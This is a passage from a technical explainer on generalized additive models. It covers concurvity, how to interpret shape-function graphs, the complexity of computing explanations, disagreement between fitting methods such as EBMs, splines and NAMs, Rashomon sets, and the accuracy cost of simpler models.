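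Checking for correlated features does not rule this out. Siems and colleagues drew a feature x1 from a normal distribution centred on zero and set x2 to its absolute value. The two have zero correlation, but a V-shaped curve for x1 reproduces x2 perfectly. They then trained a NAM to predict x2. It used both features, and the correlation between their contributions was 0.92.

More data sometimes helps. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity in the population from concurvity in a sample. If two features match for every patient in the population, no dataset can separate their effects. If they match only in one sample, a larger sample may contain enough exceptions to separate them, though flexible curves need more exceptions. If the features are strongly dependent but don't match exactly, the curves are identifiable in principle but hard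 to estimate.

On real data, the result is instability. Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs on California house prices that differed only in their random starting weights. The importance of strongly correlated features varied widely between them, and the contributions of households and population largely cancelled each other out. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the rest, was stable. (Different fitting methods disagree with each other too, which is a separate source of variation.)

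Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends directly on three features, including x5. Another feature, x3, has no direct effect, but x5 is the square of x3 plus a little noise. NAMs with the correct three features had an average error of 0.528, and NAMs with x3 in place of x5 had 0.539. The spread between runs was about 0.01, so one could hardly tell from accuracy whether the graph of x3 or x5 belonged in the model.

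### Remedies and their cost

Siems and colleagues' remedy is to penalize correlated contributions. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features. On the California data, a moderate λ reduced that average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the prediction error by about 10%. Feature importance varied less between runs, and the curves for households and population became nearly flat.

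This rules out models like C, where two large effects cancel, but it does not show which of two features matters. When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM two identical features, the penalty pushed it to rely on one of them, and which one varied from run to run. At a correlation of 0.9, it relied on the truly predictive feature more often. In the clinic example, the penalty would favour model A or its mirror image, which assigns all the effect to prescriptions. Zhang and colleagues add that zero correlation is weaker than independence. In their simulation with two strongly correlated features and an interaction, the penalty made the contributions less correlated, but they remained nonlinearly dependent.

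EBMs split a shared effect evenly, as in model B. Bosschieter and colleagues generated a million cases, copied the only useful feature and trained an EBM on both versions. The two curves were identical, each with half the effect. Even splitting is stable and treats both features alike, but it makes each look half as important. With enough near-copies, the strongest influence in a dataset could fall far down a ranking of single features, or an analyst could discard it as unimportant.

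Their solution is to report the importance of a group of features. They add up the contributions of the group's features for each person, take the absolute value of the sum, and average over everyone. After centring, models A, B and C give the same answer for medicines and prescriptions together, as long as the two numbers match. This requires no retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy, but somebody has to decide which features belong together, and the separate curves remain as arbitrary as before. It seems the most honest of these remedies, because it reports the quantity that the data determine.

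Recent theory confirms the limit. Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit, stable functional ANOVA for dependent features, but they assume that every combination of values within the features' ranges has some minimum probability density. Two copies of a feature violate this assumption because they never take different values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that subject experts have to choose between such features, and would rather show those experts several good models than one.

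### What one graph can mean

Even when the data separate the features and the analyst has stated the weighting, people can read a curve in different ways. Only the arithmetic reading needs no further assumptions. On that reading, the curve shows how much the falls model adds to the score when someone enters a slower walking speed. This is true by construction, even of model C. In a plain GAM, this reading is enough to check the software or to find out which input would change a decision.

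Reading the curve as an association also requires the model to fit well and concurvity to be low. On this reading, among people who are alike on all the other features in the model, slower walkers fall more often, by roughly the amount shown. The condition about the other features is easy to forget, and dropping it can reverse the conclusion.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part that is due to age. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the model adds 0.1 to the score for each unit above normal. The score then rises by 0.1 per unit of pressure and falls by 0.05 per year of age. The age curve slopes steadily downwards, although old and young people get the disease equally often. The slope is correct for people with the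 same blood pressure, because an older person with that reading has less excess pressure. Someone who took it to mean that older people get the disease less often would be wrong.

Statisticians call a variable like age here a suppressor. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show that GAM curves can make suppressors look important, and propose a correction named PatternGAM. It predicts the outcome from the values of one shape function alone, then rescales the curve by the resulting coefficient. A pure suppressor predicts nothing alone, so its curve becomes flat. In data on deaths in intensive care, they found that the model used one feature in the opposite direction to that feature's own association with death, and barely used another that was predictive alone. Many readers probably want to know how each feature relates to the outcome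 on its own, and the rescaled curves show this. But the rescaled curves no longer add up to the model's score, so an analyst who shows them should show the original curves too.

A causal reading claims that changing the feature would change the outcome, and neither kind of curve supports that claim without knowledge from outside the model. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces suppression to colliders, which are variables that two others influence. In the example, age and the disease process both affect blood pressure, so comparing people with equal blood pressure creates a link between age and disease that does not otherwise exist. Clark and colleagues cite a case where a high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes until the analysis accounted for the causal relations between the features. Treatment can mislead in the same way, as when asthma appears to protect pneumonia patients.

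A curve can also leave out a real effect. The 78-year-old woman's doctor may wonder whether stopping two of her six medicines would make a fall less likely. The medicines table gives a difference of 0.5 between six medicines and four, for people who walk at the same speed. If the medicines make her unsteady and slow, the walking table includes part of their harm, and stopping them could help more than 0.5 suggests. If she takes them for a condition that causes falls, stopping them could help less, or do harm.

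## How hard it is to compute explanations of an additive model

A computer can add up the contributions to one patient's score almost instantly, even if the model has many curves. Other questions are about people with different feature values. A clinic might want to know whether the 78-year-old woman would still go without a referral if she were older, or whether a particular feature ever changes the referral decision. The obvious method is to try every combination of values. The falls model has 64 combinations, but a model with 40 features and four values for each has about 10^24.

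Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that whether the additive form makes explanations easier to compute depends on the question asked, the kind of curve and the values the features can take.

### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains problems, such as sorting a list, for which some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size (its square, for example).

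NP contains the yes/no problems where anyone can quickly check a proposed proof of a yes, although finding the proof may take much longer. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. A problem is coNP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem where anyone can quickly check a proposed proof of a no. Such an algorithm would also refute the conjecture.

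#P covers counting, for instance how many selections from the list reach the total. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, and researchers believe this is harder than finding one solution.

These classes all describe the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most cases in practice are easy.

### Four questions about a decision

Suppose again that the clinic refers everyone whose score is at least 0, which means a risk of at least 50%. Bassan and colleagues' main questions, applied to this clinic, are as follows.

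A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values for this person guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The minimum sufficient reason is the smallest such set. The 78-year-old woman scores −2.1, so she gets no referral. Her walking speed alone is a sufficient reason, because at that speed even someone aged 85 or over who takes eight or more medicines scores only −2.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.6 = −1.1.

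A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to reverse the decision. The minimum change required is the number of features in the smallest such set. For the woman, that number is two. Slowing to below 0.6 metres per second brings her score to −0.4, which is as close to 0 as any single change can bring it. Going up to eight or more medicines adds the 0.4 needed to reach 0.

A feature is redundant if changing it never changes anybody's decision. This question is about the whole model and not about one person.

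Shapley values divide a prediction among the features. Bassan and colleagues assume that the features are independent and distinguish dividing the score (regression) from dividing the yes/no decision (classification).

### The easy case

In this example, a patient has a score of +1.0, and a score of at least 0 again means a referral. Each of five features has a worst-case drop, which is the most that changing the feature could lower the score. It equals the curve's value for the patient minus the curve's lowest value. The five drops here are 2.0, 1.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

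If the first two features stay fixed, the other three can lower the score by at most 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. The score then stays at 0.1 or above, so these two features are a sufficient reason. No single feature is sufficient, because fixing only the first still allows a total drop of 2.1, and fixing only one of the others allows a larger drop.

In general, a set S is sufficient for a referral with score s exactly when

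Σ (drops of the features outside S) ≤ s

We therefore find the smallest S by fixing features in order of their drops, largest first, until the condition holds, because no other set of the same size could remove more of the possible drop in the score. The same ranking gives the minimum change, which here is one feature, since changing the first can bring the score down to −1.0.

Nobody has to try combinations, because the lowest score of a plain GAM is the sum of its curves' separate lowest points. (The definition does count combinations that never occur, such as nine medicines on no prescriptions, and this can make a reason longer than any real patient requires.)

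Besides additivity, the method needs only the lowest and highest points of every curve. To find them in a table, a program reads through the entries. For a cubic spline, it checks the ends of each piece and the points where the slope is zero, which it finds by solving an equation.

### Results by question and type of curve

The table gives the results as Bassan and colleagues state them. "Fast" means the problem is in P. "Hard" means it is NP-hard or coNP-hard for reasons, changes and redundancy, and #P-hard for Shapley values.

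| Values a feature can take | Curves | Smallest sufficient reason or change | Redundancy | Shapley values, regression | Shapley values, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list | Any | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard, but fast with coarse numbers |
| Whole numbers in a range | Splines | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| Whole numbers in a range | NAMs, EBMs | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Any number in a range | Splines | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
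| Any number in a range | NAMs, EBMs | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A range of whole numbers differs from a short list because the input's size depends on the number of digits needed to write the range's limits, not on the number of values between them. Forty binary digits are enough for a range of a trillion values, which is too many to go through one by one.

### Where EBMs belong

The entries for EBMs look wrong. Bassan and colleagues' appendix defines an EBM's curve in the usual way, as a weighted sum of single-feature decision trees, which makes it a step function. If 300 trees have three thresholds each, the curve has at most 901 steps, and a program can find the lowest step by evaluating the trees once per step. The same appendix proves that sufficient reasons and minimum changes are fast to compute for any GAM whose curves have extremes that are quick to find.

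The hardness proof for EBMs wrongly assumes that the test "x is at least 4" reveals whether the binary digit for 4 is a 1. The number 8 passes this test, but in binary it is 1000, where the digit for 4 is 0. The proof relies on this assumption to encode many yes/no variables in the binary digits of one number. For Shapley values in regression, the argument relies on converting EBMs into NAMs. This shows that EBMs are no harder than NAMs, but the proof has to show that they are at least as hard.

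EBM software stores each curve as a finite table of bins. The manual for an R version, CRAN's *Package {ebm}*, gives a default maximum of 1,024 bins per feature, so with that setting a model with 40 features has at most 40,960 entries. An EBM without heatmaps therefore belongs in the table's first row. Its sufficient reasons, minimum changes and Shapley values of the score are fast to compute, but redundancy and Shapley values of the decision remain hard.

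### Dips that a plot can miss

The result for NAMs has a different proof. Bassan and colleagues build a single-input network whose first layers extract the input's binary digits. Later layers use those digits as the true/false variables of a logical formula. The network's output crosses the decision threshold only at inputs whose digits make the formula true, and deciding whether a formula can be made true is a standard NP-hard problem. So even when a NAM has just one feature, it can be hard to tell whether it gives every input the same decision.

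With 40 digits, the crossing could be at any of a trillion places. A plot of a NAM's curve shows everything the network does only if the plot is fine enough, and no printable plot would be fine enough for this construction.

Training is unlikely to produce such a curve, and explanations of trained NAMs can be computed in practice. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output. The verifier narrows the bounds on each curve's lowest point until the features can be ranked by their drops, and a search through the ranking then finds the smallest sufficient reason. The other features may vary only within a small region around the patient's values, so the guarantee is weaker than the one above. On datasets about breast cancer, credit and home loans, the reasons averaged 4.0, 3.8 and 5.6 features and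 took 36, 133 and 318 seconds to find.

They also tried replacing each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced points on the curve, which is roughly how people plot a NAM. This took five to seven seconds on the credit and home loan data and gave shorter reasons, averaging 2.7 and 3.0 features. But the verifier could confirm only 31% of the reasons on the credit data and 25% on the home loan data. If the points miss a dip in a feature's curve, the feature's drop looks too small and the feature may be left out of the reason. This problem is of more practical concern than NP-hardness because it arose with ordinary trained models.

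### Shapley values and counting

For the score, Shapley values are easy to compute, because they are just the centred curves:

φj = fj(xj) − E[fj]

For a spline, the average is an integral that a computer can evaluate quickly. (The paper's version has an extra factor of 1/n, a slip that does not affect the complexity.)

The yes/no decision is not additive, because a contribution matters only if it carries the total across the threshold. The man of 86 who takes nine medicines and walks at 0.7 metres per second scores exactly 0 and gets a referral. Treat all 64 combinations in the falls model as equally likely. The share that leads to a referral depends on which of his values one already knows:

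| Known about him | Combinations with a referral | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 64 | 6.25% |
| Age | 3 of 16 | 18.75% |
| Medicines | 3 of 16 | 18.75% |
| Walking speed | 1 of 16 | 6.25% |
| Age and medicines | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Age and walking speed | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Medicines and walking speed | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| All three | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The share rises by 12.5 percentage points if we learn about his medicines first, and by 75 if we learn about them last. Averaging over all six orders gives Shapley values of 37.5 points for medicines, 37.5 for age and 18.75 for walking speed. For his score, the values are 0.625 for medicines, 0.775 for age and 0.275 for walking speed. Age therefore contributes more than medicines to the score, but the two contribute equally to the decision.

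The second calculation required counting combinations, and this makes the problem #P-hard. It is #P-hard even for linear models, which are the simplest GAMs.

In practice, rounding often avoids this problem. Suppose that 40 features have four table entries each, all between −1 and 1 and rounded to one decimal. There are still about 10^24 combinations, but only 801 possible totals. A program can go through the features one at a time and record how many combinations lead to each total, which takes about 130,000 additions. Bassan and colleagues prove that this kind of method works for any GAM whose features each take few values, as long as the numbers are coarse. Rounding can change the decision for combinations very close to the threshold, so the result describes a slightly different model.

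### A visible step that never matters

Deciding whether a feature is redundant is computationally hard even when each feature has only two values and the curves are as simple as possible. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved this for linear classifiers in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, and the later paper extends the result to GAMs.

We can see where the difficulty comes from if we give the falls model a fourth table that contributes 0.05 for people who live alone and 0 for everyone else. Living alone then slightly raises the predicted risk but never changes a referral, although anyone who reads the table will conclude that it matters. All the other entries have one decimal, so without the new table every score is a multiple of 0.1. The highest score below the threshold is −0.1, and adding 0.05 does not raise it to 0.

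Seeing this requires knowing which totals all the other tables can reach together. When there are many features and the decimals follow no convenient pattern, checking whether any total falls just below the threshold is much like finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. Coarse rounding helps here too, because a program can then list the possible totals.

Splines over continuous values avoid the problem. Unless the model gives everyone the same decision, the total of the other features can come arbitrarily close to the threshold, so any curve that isn't flat will change somebody's decision. A reader can therefore tell from a feature's graph alone whether that feature can change a decision. This reasoning fails for EBMs because their curves jump.

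### What heatmaps change

All the fast methods for finding sufficient reasons require that terms not share features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two heatmaps share a feature. At the patient's value of the shared feature, the heatmaps contribute −2 and 3, and at its other value they contribute 3 and −2. The score is 1 either way, so this feature can vary freely. Adding up the two heatmaps' separate worst cases would give −4, which would wrongly imply that changing the feature could change the prediction.

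Once a NAM may contain terms with up to some fixed number of features, finding the smallest sufficient reason is provably as hard as it is for neural networks in general. The problem would remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly.

Pairwise interactions alone make it hard to check sufficient reasons, even when each heatmap is tiny. Max-cut is the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A GA2M can represent this problem with a yes/no feature for each point and a heatmap for each link that contributes −1 when the link's two points are in different groups and 0 otherwise. An input with the lowest possible score then gives the best division. Therefore, no fast method can check sufficient reasons for every GA2M unless P = NP.

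Refaeli and colleagues found two ways to keep the problem manageable. One is to require a stricter kind of reason, which must hold even if each term takes its own worst-case value of a shared feature. Such a reason is still valid but may include more features than necessary. The other is to train the model so that its interactions connect only small, separate groups of features, so the groups' worst cases add up as before. On nine datasets, again with small changes to the inputs, the method for separate groups took between 40 and 867 seconds on average. Its reasons used between 1.6% and 31% of the features and were smaller on average than those from two standard methods on every dataset.

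### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of judging interpretability by complexity in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call one type of model more interpretable than another with respect to a question if the question is in a lower complexity class for it. With yes/no features, finding the smallest sufficient reason is in P for linear models, NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP) for decision trees, and harder still for neural networks. Counting the combinations that lead to a decision is in P for trees but #P-complete for both linear models and networks, though a fast algorithm can approximate the count for linear models as closely as one likes. Neural networks are never more interpretable than the other two, and whether trees or linear models are more interpretable depends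 on the question. GAMs made of splines or short tables rank with linear models on both questions.

Bassan, Amir and Katz state a strong version of the idea, that a model is uninterpretable if its explanations are intractable to compute. Barceló and colleagues are more careful and do not present their measure as definitive. They point out that it covers only the worst case and depends on the choice of questions.

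The result for decision trees supports their caution. Someone who traces a patient's path through a small tree gets a sufficient reason immediately, because the answers along the path guarantee the decision. Only the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find, and few readers need it.

Problems that are hard for computers are also hard for people, because a person following a fixed procedure cannot do better than a computer in the worst case. Some questions about large models are therefore out of reach for everyone, even when the whole model is visible. For example, there may be no practical way to tell whether a feature of a linear classifier ever changes a decision, although the classifier is just a list of numbers.

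The reverse inference, from easy for a computer to easy for a person, is much weaker. A nurse could use the three falls tables to confirm that the woman's walking speed rules out a referral. For an EBM with 40 curves of 1,024 steps, a program would find the smallest sufficient reason in well under a second, but the nurse would have to trust the result without checking it.

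## Different fitting methods, equal accuracy, different graphs

Splines, trees and neural networks can produce different graphs from the same data, partly because of concurvity and partly because these methods smooth the curves differently. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) examined how much the graphs differ between equally accurate models.

### Nine methods on ten datasets

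Chang and colleagues used ten datasets with yes/no outcomes, six of them medical. The datasets ranged in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 transactions screened for fraud, and had between 6 and 57 features. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows seven of their nine methods; the other two were deliberately crude and had average AUCs of 85.2% and 83.5%.

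| Method | How it fits the curves | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, taking the features in turn | 86.6% |
| XGB | Trees with one split, most useful feature first | 86.6% |
| XGB-L2 | Trees with one split, each on a randomly chosen feature | 86.5% |
| Spline | Smooth cubic pieces with a roughness penalty | 86.5% |
| FLAM | A separate number for each value of a feature, with a penalty on differences between neighbours | 86.4% |
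| EBM-BF | Like EBM, but most useful feature first | 86.2% |
| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 85.3% |

EBM, XGB, Spline and FLAM are within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy, and each varied by more than that between repeated runs on any single dataset. Dropping the additive restriction hardly helped on average, since random forests reached 85.5% and boosted trees with three levels 86.6%. The exception was one of the two intensive-care datasets, where the forest reached 86.0% and no GAM got above 83.5%. Accuracy therefore gives an analyst almost no reason to prefer one of the four GAMs over another, but their graphs can disagree about basic facts.

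### Race in the COMPAS data

The COMPAS dataset describes 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by six features, and the models predict who will reoffend. Spline, FLAM and EBM-BF have AUCs of 74.3%, 74.2% and 74.5%. Predicted risk depends on race in the Spline and FLAM graphs, but race has almost no effect in the EBM-BF graph. The Spline and FLAM graphs differ from each other on length of stay in jail, with risk climbing steeply as the stay gets longer in the Spline model and staying flat in the FLAM model.

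EBM-BF makes little direct use of race because it adds each new tree to whichever feature reduces the error most. If a stronger feature is correlated with race, its trees account for most of what race would have explained. An ordinary EBM divides shared effects among the features, so its graph for race shows an effect. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which model is closer to the causal truth. They prefer the ordinary EBM for audits, since an auditor who saw only EBM-BF's flat graph for race might never look for a disparity.

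They also argue that models that concentrate on a few features can be unfair to small groups. They compare the models' loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. EBM-BF's loss was 0.49% higher than the EBM's overall, but 6.48% higher for the 31 Asian defendants. For the 11 Native Americans, it was 2.26% lower. These groups are too small to support a conclusion.

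US census data on income give better evidence. EBM-BF's loss was 5.27% higher overall, 7.13% higher for the 311 people in the Indian/Eskimo category and 19.05% higher for the 271 people in the "other" category. Removing race from the ordinary EBM raised its loss by only 0.15% overall, but by 5.61% for people in the Indian/Eskimo category. A feature that improves predictions for only a few people can therefore disappear from the graphs with almost no effect on average accuracy.

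Researchers disagree about whether using many features is good or bad. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, treat a model as less interpretable when it has more features, more interactions or more curves that change direction. An EBM always gets the worst possible score on number of features, because its training cycles through all of them. Chang and colleagues give EBMs the best rank for the same behaviour. Both positions are reasonable, because a short list of graphs is easier to read and a long one is less likely to leave out a feature that someone should worry about.

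### Jumps in the intensive-care data

One of the intensive-care datasets, MIMIC-II, contains 24,508 patients, of whom 12% died. One feature, PFratio, measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Hospitals usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A group of low-risk patients therefore has exactly that value.

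The EBM and FLAM curves drop sharply at 332 because of an error in the data. The Spline curve cannot drop and recover within such a narrow range, so it bends from 300 to 600 instead. This hides the error and underestimates the risk of patients in that range whose values were correct.

For systolic blood pressure, the EBM and XGB curves dip near 175, 200 and 225, while the Spline and FLAM curves do not. Chang and colleagues think the dips appear because doctors treat patients more aggressively once their blood pressure passes a round number. Although risk rises with blood pressure, patients just above that number would then do better than those just below it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not check it against treatment records, and one of their own experiments gives a reason to doubt it.

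### A test with known curves

The true curves are unknown in real data, so Chang and colleagues built test datasets in which they were known. They fitted a GAM to real data and treated its curves as the truth. They then kept the real patients' features but replaced their outcomes with new ones drawn from the GAM's predictions. Using five kinds of GAM and six real datasets, they made thirty test datasets. Finally, they fitted each method to the new outcomes and measured the distance between its curves and the true ones.

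Each method tended to do best on data generated by a model of its own kind. Splines recovered smooth curves well but did poorly on FLAM's flat curves with jumps, while FLAM did poorly on smooth ones. Even when the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models produced an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

These are two of the three places where the trees had produced dips when fitted to the real data. The artificial outcomes came from a smooth curve, so they contained no treatment thresholds. The distribution of the readings, or the way trees divide them, must therefore be enough to produce a jump there. Treatment could still partly explain the real dips, but their appearance in a tree-based graph is weak evidence that it does.

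Chang and colleagues scored the methods on each test dataset, giving 100 points to the method whose curves were closest to the true ones and 0 to the method whose curves were furthest away. They took each method's worst score across the five generators and averaged these over the six real datasets. FLAM got 53.8, XGB 52.2, EBM 38.1 and Spline 35.1, so by this measure EBMs are barely better than splines at recovering the true curves. Splines had the largest gap between their rank on accuracy and their rank on recovering the curves, so their accuracy is the least reliable guide to whether the graphs are right.

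The paper ranks each method on six properties, sums the ranks, and recommends tree-based GAMs. EBM has the best total, 12.5, followed by XGB with 13, FLAM with 17 and Spline with 22. Co-author Rich Caruana helped develop EBMs, and the work came out of an internship at Microsoft Research, where he worked. The result depends on which properties are counted. Without the one that rewards using many features, XGB leads with 9, and EBM (11.5) is about level with FLAM (12). Another property is detecting anomalies, including the uncertain dips in blood pressure. Trees still rank well ahead of splines, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out small datasets, where smoothing might help most.

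### The smoothing dilemma

A little arithmetic shows why no setting for smoothness is safe. Suppose that everyone in a dataset has a 10% risk of falling, whatever their age, and that an analyst estimates a separate step for each year of age from 100 people. The standard error of each step, in log-odds, is

1 / √(n · p · (1 − p)) = 1 / √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.33

The true curve is flat, but chance alone would make the graph jagged, with neighbouring steps differing by around 0.5. The real steps in the falls model's age table are between 0.3 and 0.6, so a reader could not tell them from noise.

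Averaging over 25 neighbouring ages reduces the standard error to 0.07, and the graph looks almost flat, as it should. But if risk really dropped by a full point at one age, perhaps because people of that age get a free check-up, the same averaging would shrink the drop to 0.04, which is too small to see on the graph.

A smoother graph is easier to read but may hide real structure, while the steps in a jagged graph may be real structure or noise. A reader cannot settle either question by looking at one graph. It helps to know how many people's data each step is based on, and whether the step reappears when the model is fitted to other samples or by another method.

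Choosing the amount of smoothing by cross-validation does not fully solve the problem either, because a jump that affects one patient in a thousand hardly changes the average error.

In *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in the census data on income. In their spline model, the effect of age rises until about 50, falls slightly until 70 and then rises again. The EBM curve has a similar outline with many extra peaks, and the curves for capital gains differ more between methods. NAMs at their default settings overfitted so badly that the researchers could not produce comprehensible graphs. They suggest that future software should let users choose between smooth and jagged curves, but users would still have to know which kind to believe.

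### Sets of nearly equally good models

Instead of comparing a few methods, one can try to describe all the good models at once. Such a collection is known as a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, presented the first method for approximating this set for GAMs made of step functions. They score each model by

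total loss = misfit + λ₂ · (size of the steps' values) + λₛ · (number of steps)

and include every model whose total loss is below a threshold, usually 1% above the best.

The set is infinite, so it needs a compact description. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, a model is a list of step heights. Near the best model, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, so the lists with a loss below the threshold approximately fill an ellipsoid. The algorithm makes this ellipsoid as large as it can while keeping nearly all of its points inside the true set. Analysts can then sample thousands of good models from it without refitting. Requiring two neighbouring steps to have the same height selects a slice of the ellipsoid, which gives the good models with fewer steps.

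Zhong and colleagues applied this to a deep dip near 330 in the PFratio curve. Of 10,000 models sampled from the set, 7,012 had a downward jump at that position, and some of the others had an upward jump. The step covers only 0.012% of the data, or about three patients. Changing one patient's score by 5 points, which multiplies the odds by nearly 150, changes that patient's loss by at most 5. For three patients out of 24,508, the average loss changes by at most 5 × 3/24,508, or about 0.0006. If the best loss is around 0.3, a plausible figure when 12% of patients die, the 1% tolerance is 0.003, so the curve can take almost any value at that step and stay within the tolerance.

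The other explanation of the jump is the filled-in average, which Zhong and colleagues give in an appendix, as Chang and colleagues did. It fits poorly here, because three patients are too few to be the whole group with filled-in values. The most likely explanation is that the narrow step lies right beside the filled-in value, so the graph combines a real feature of the data with an almost arbitrary one.

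A reader can draw firmer conclusions when all the good models agree. In a diabetes dataset, glucose was the most important feature across the good models, and it remained important even in the model that relied on it least. An analyst can report this without defending the choice of one model. Where the good models disagree, as they do about the direction of the PFratio jump, the data do not settle the question, and it would be premature to explain why risk falls there.

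Agreement among the good models is limited evidence, though, because they might all reproduce the same error in the data. The set also contains only step functions of a certain kind, so it does not cover the disagreement between trees and splines. The proportion, 7,012 out of 10,000, depends on the threshold, the penalties and the sampling method, so it does not mean that the jump has a 70% chance of being real.

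A generous threshold would include graphs from noticeably worse models. On the COMPAS data, the best model had an AUC of 0.748 on new cases. Models sampled from within 1% of the best loss averaged 0.742, and those sampled from within 10% averaged 0.704.

Experts can also use the set to correct a graph without guessing at the consequences. In the diabetes data, the blood-pressure curve had an unexpected jump near 60. A user could ask for a curve that only falls, and the program found a suitable model within the set in 0.04 seconds. For PFratio, one way of removing the jump by hand gave a model within the set. Another gave a model outside it, and the closest model in the set kept a small jump. Experts can therefore see which edits keep the model in the set, but not whether the edited curve is true.

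### What simpler graphs cost in accuracy

If models with simple graphs were as accurate as models with complicated ones, there would be less reason to accept the complicated graphs. In one early comparison, Zschech and colleagues tested five additive or similar models against six standard ones on twelve datasets. Black boxes were best on eight datasets and additive models on five, counting ties. The researchers called the remaining gaps marginal and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability.

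Their results for bicycle rentals are less reassuring. The EBM's error was 0.060, 46% higher than the best black box's 0.041. The spline model's error was 0.182, over four times that of the black box. We can't attribute all of the gap between the EBM and the spline model to smoothness, because the EBM also had ten heatmaps and the spline model had none.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They compared seven GAMs with seven standard models on twenty datasets and tuned each model's settings, which took 68,500 model runs. They reached the same conclusion about accuracy, and assessed interpretability by examining the models' graphs themselves.

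*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a more recent paper, compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, many more than earlier work, and its results are less uniform. For numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually perform best. For yes/no outcomes, the ranking is not stable enough to recommend one type of model in general. Methods that search specifically for small models took considerably longer to train.

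*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a new spline-based model on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 for numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 for both two-way and multi-way classification, which is strong for an additive model. But it uses every possible pair of features, or 435 heatmaps for 30 features, and combines splines at three levels of detail. Its training objective includes a roughness penalty, but the researchers set the penalty's weight to zero. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence of how well a model with a few smooth graphs would predict.

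Some of its graphs also have pronounced bends where there are no data. To investigate whether these bends were errors or useful extrapolation, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed connected regions from the training data and tested models on the missing part. Accuracy fell less for their model than for LightGBM, a leading black box, on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.247 in R², the share of variance explained, with p = 0.006 in one test and 0.023 in another. Two datasets account for most of this advantage, and without them the average is about 0.10. The additive form may well help beyond the data, but these results do not show that any particular bend is right. The researchers print a histogram of the data behind each curve, so readers can at least see where the curve is a guess.

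*Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (Shankar and Cohen, 2026) measured more directly how simplifying a GAM affects its error, though only on California house prices. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combined and altered candidate GAMs, varying whether each feature was fitted with a spline, fitted with a straight line or left out. It searched for models with low error and low complexity. The complexity score depends on the share of features used and the width of the confidence intervals around the curves. The table shows the results averaged over five runs.

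| Model | Typical error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAM, splines for all eight features | $67,300 | 0.44 |
| Search result with the lowest error | $65,200 | 0.28 |
| Compromise | $68,300 | 0.11 |
| Simplest search result | $73,400 | 0.05 |

The first simplification reduced the error, presumably because the standard model was fitting noise. The compromise lost about 1% in accuracy compared with the standard model, and the simplest model lost about 9%. The complexity score doesn't account for how much a curve bends, so these figures mostly show how accuracy changes when a model has fewer and more certain terms.

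In one run, the standard GAM had a wiggly curve for house age, while the search dropped the feature. Shankar and Cohen count this as a gain in interpretability because nobody has to explain the wiggles. But it is also the kind of omission that Chang and colleagues warned about. A reader of the simpler model cannot tell whether house age is irrelevant or other features have taken over its effect.

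### Several curves instead of a heatmap

Locally additive models, which use simple rules to choose between several curves for a feature, are a compromise between plain GAMs and models with heatmaps. In the earlier bicycle rental example, the curve for working days adds 246 rentals to the prediction at 8 a.m., and the curve for days off subtracts 122.

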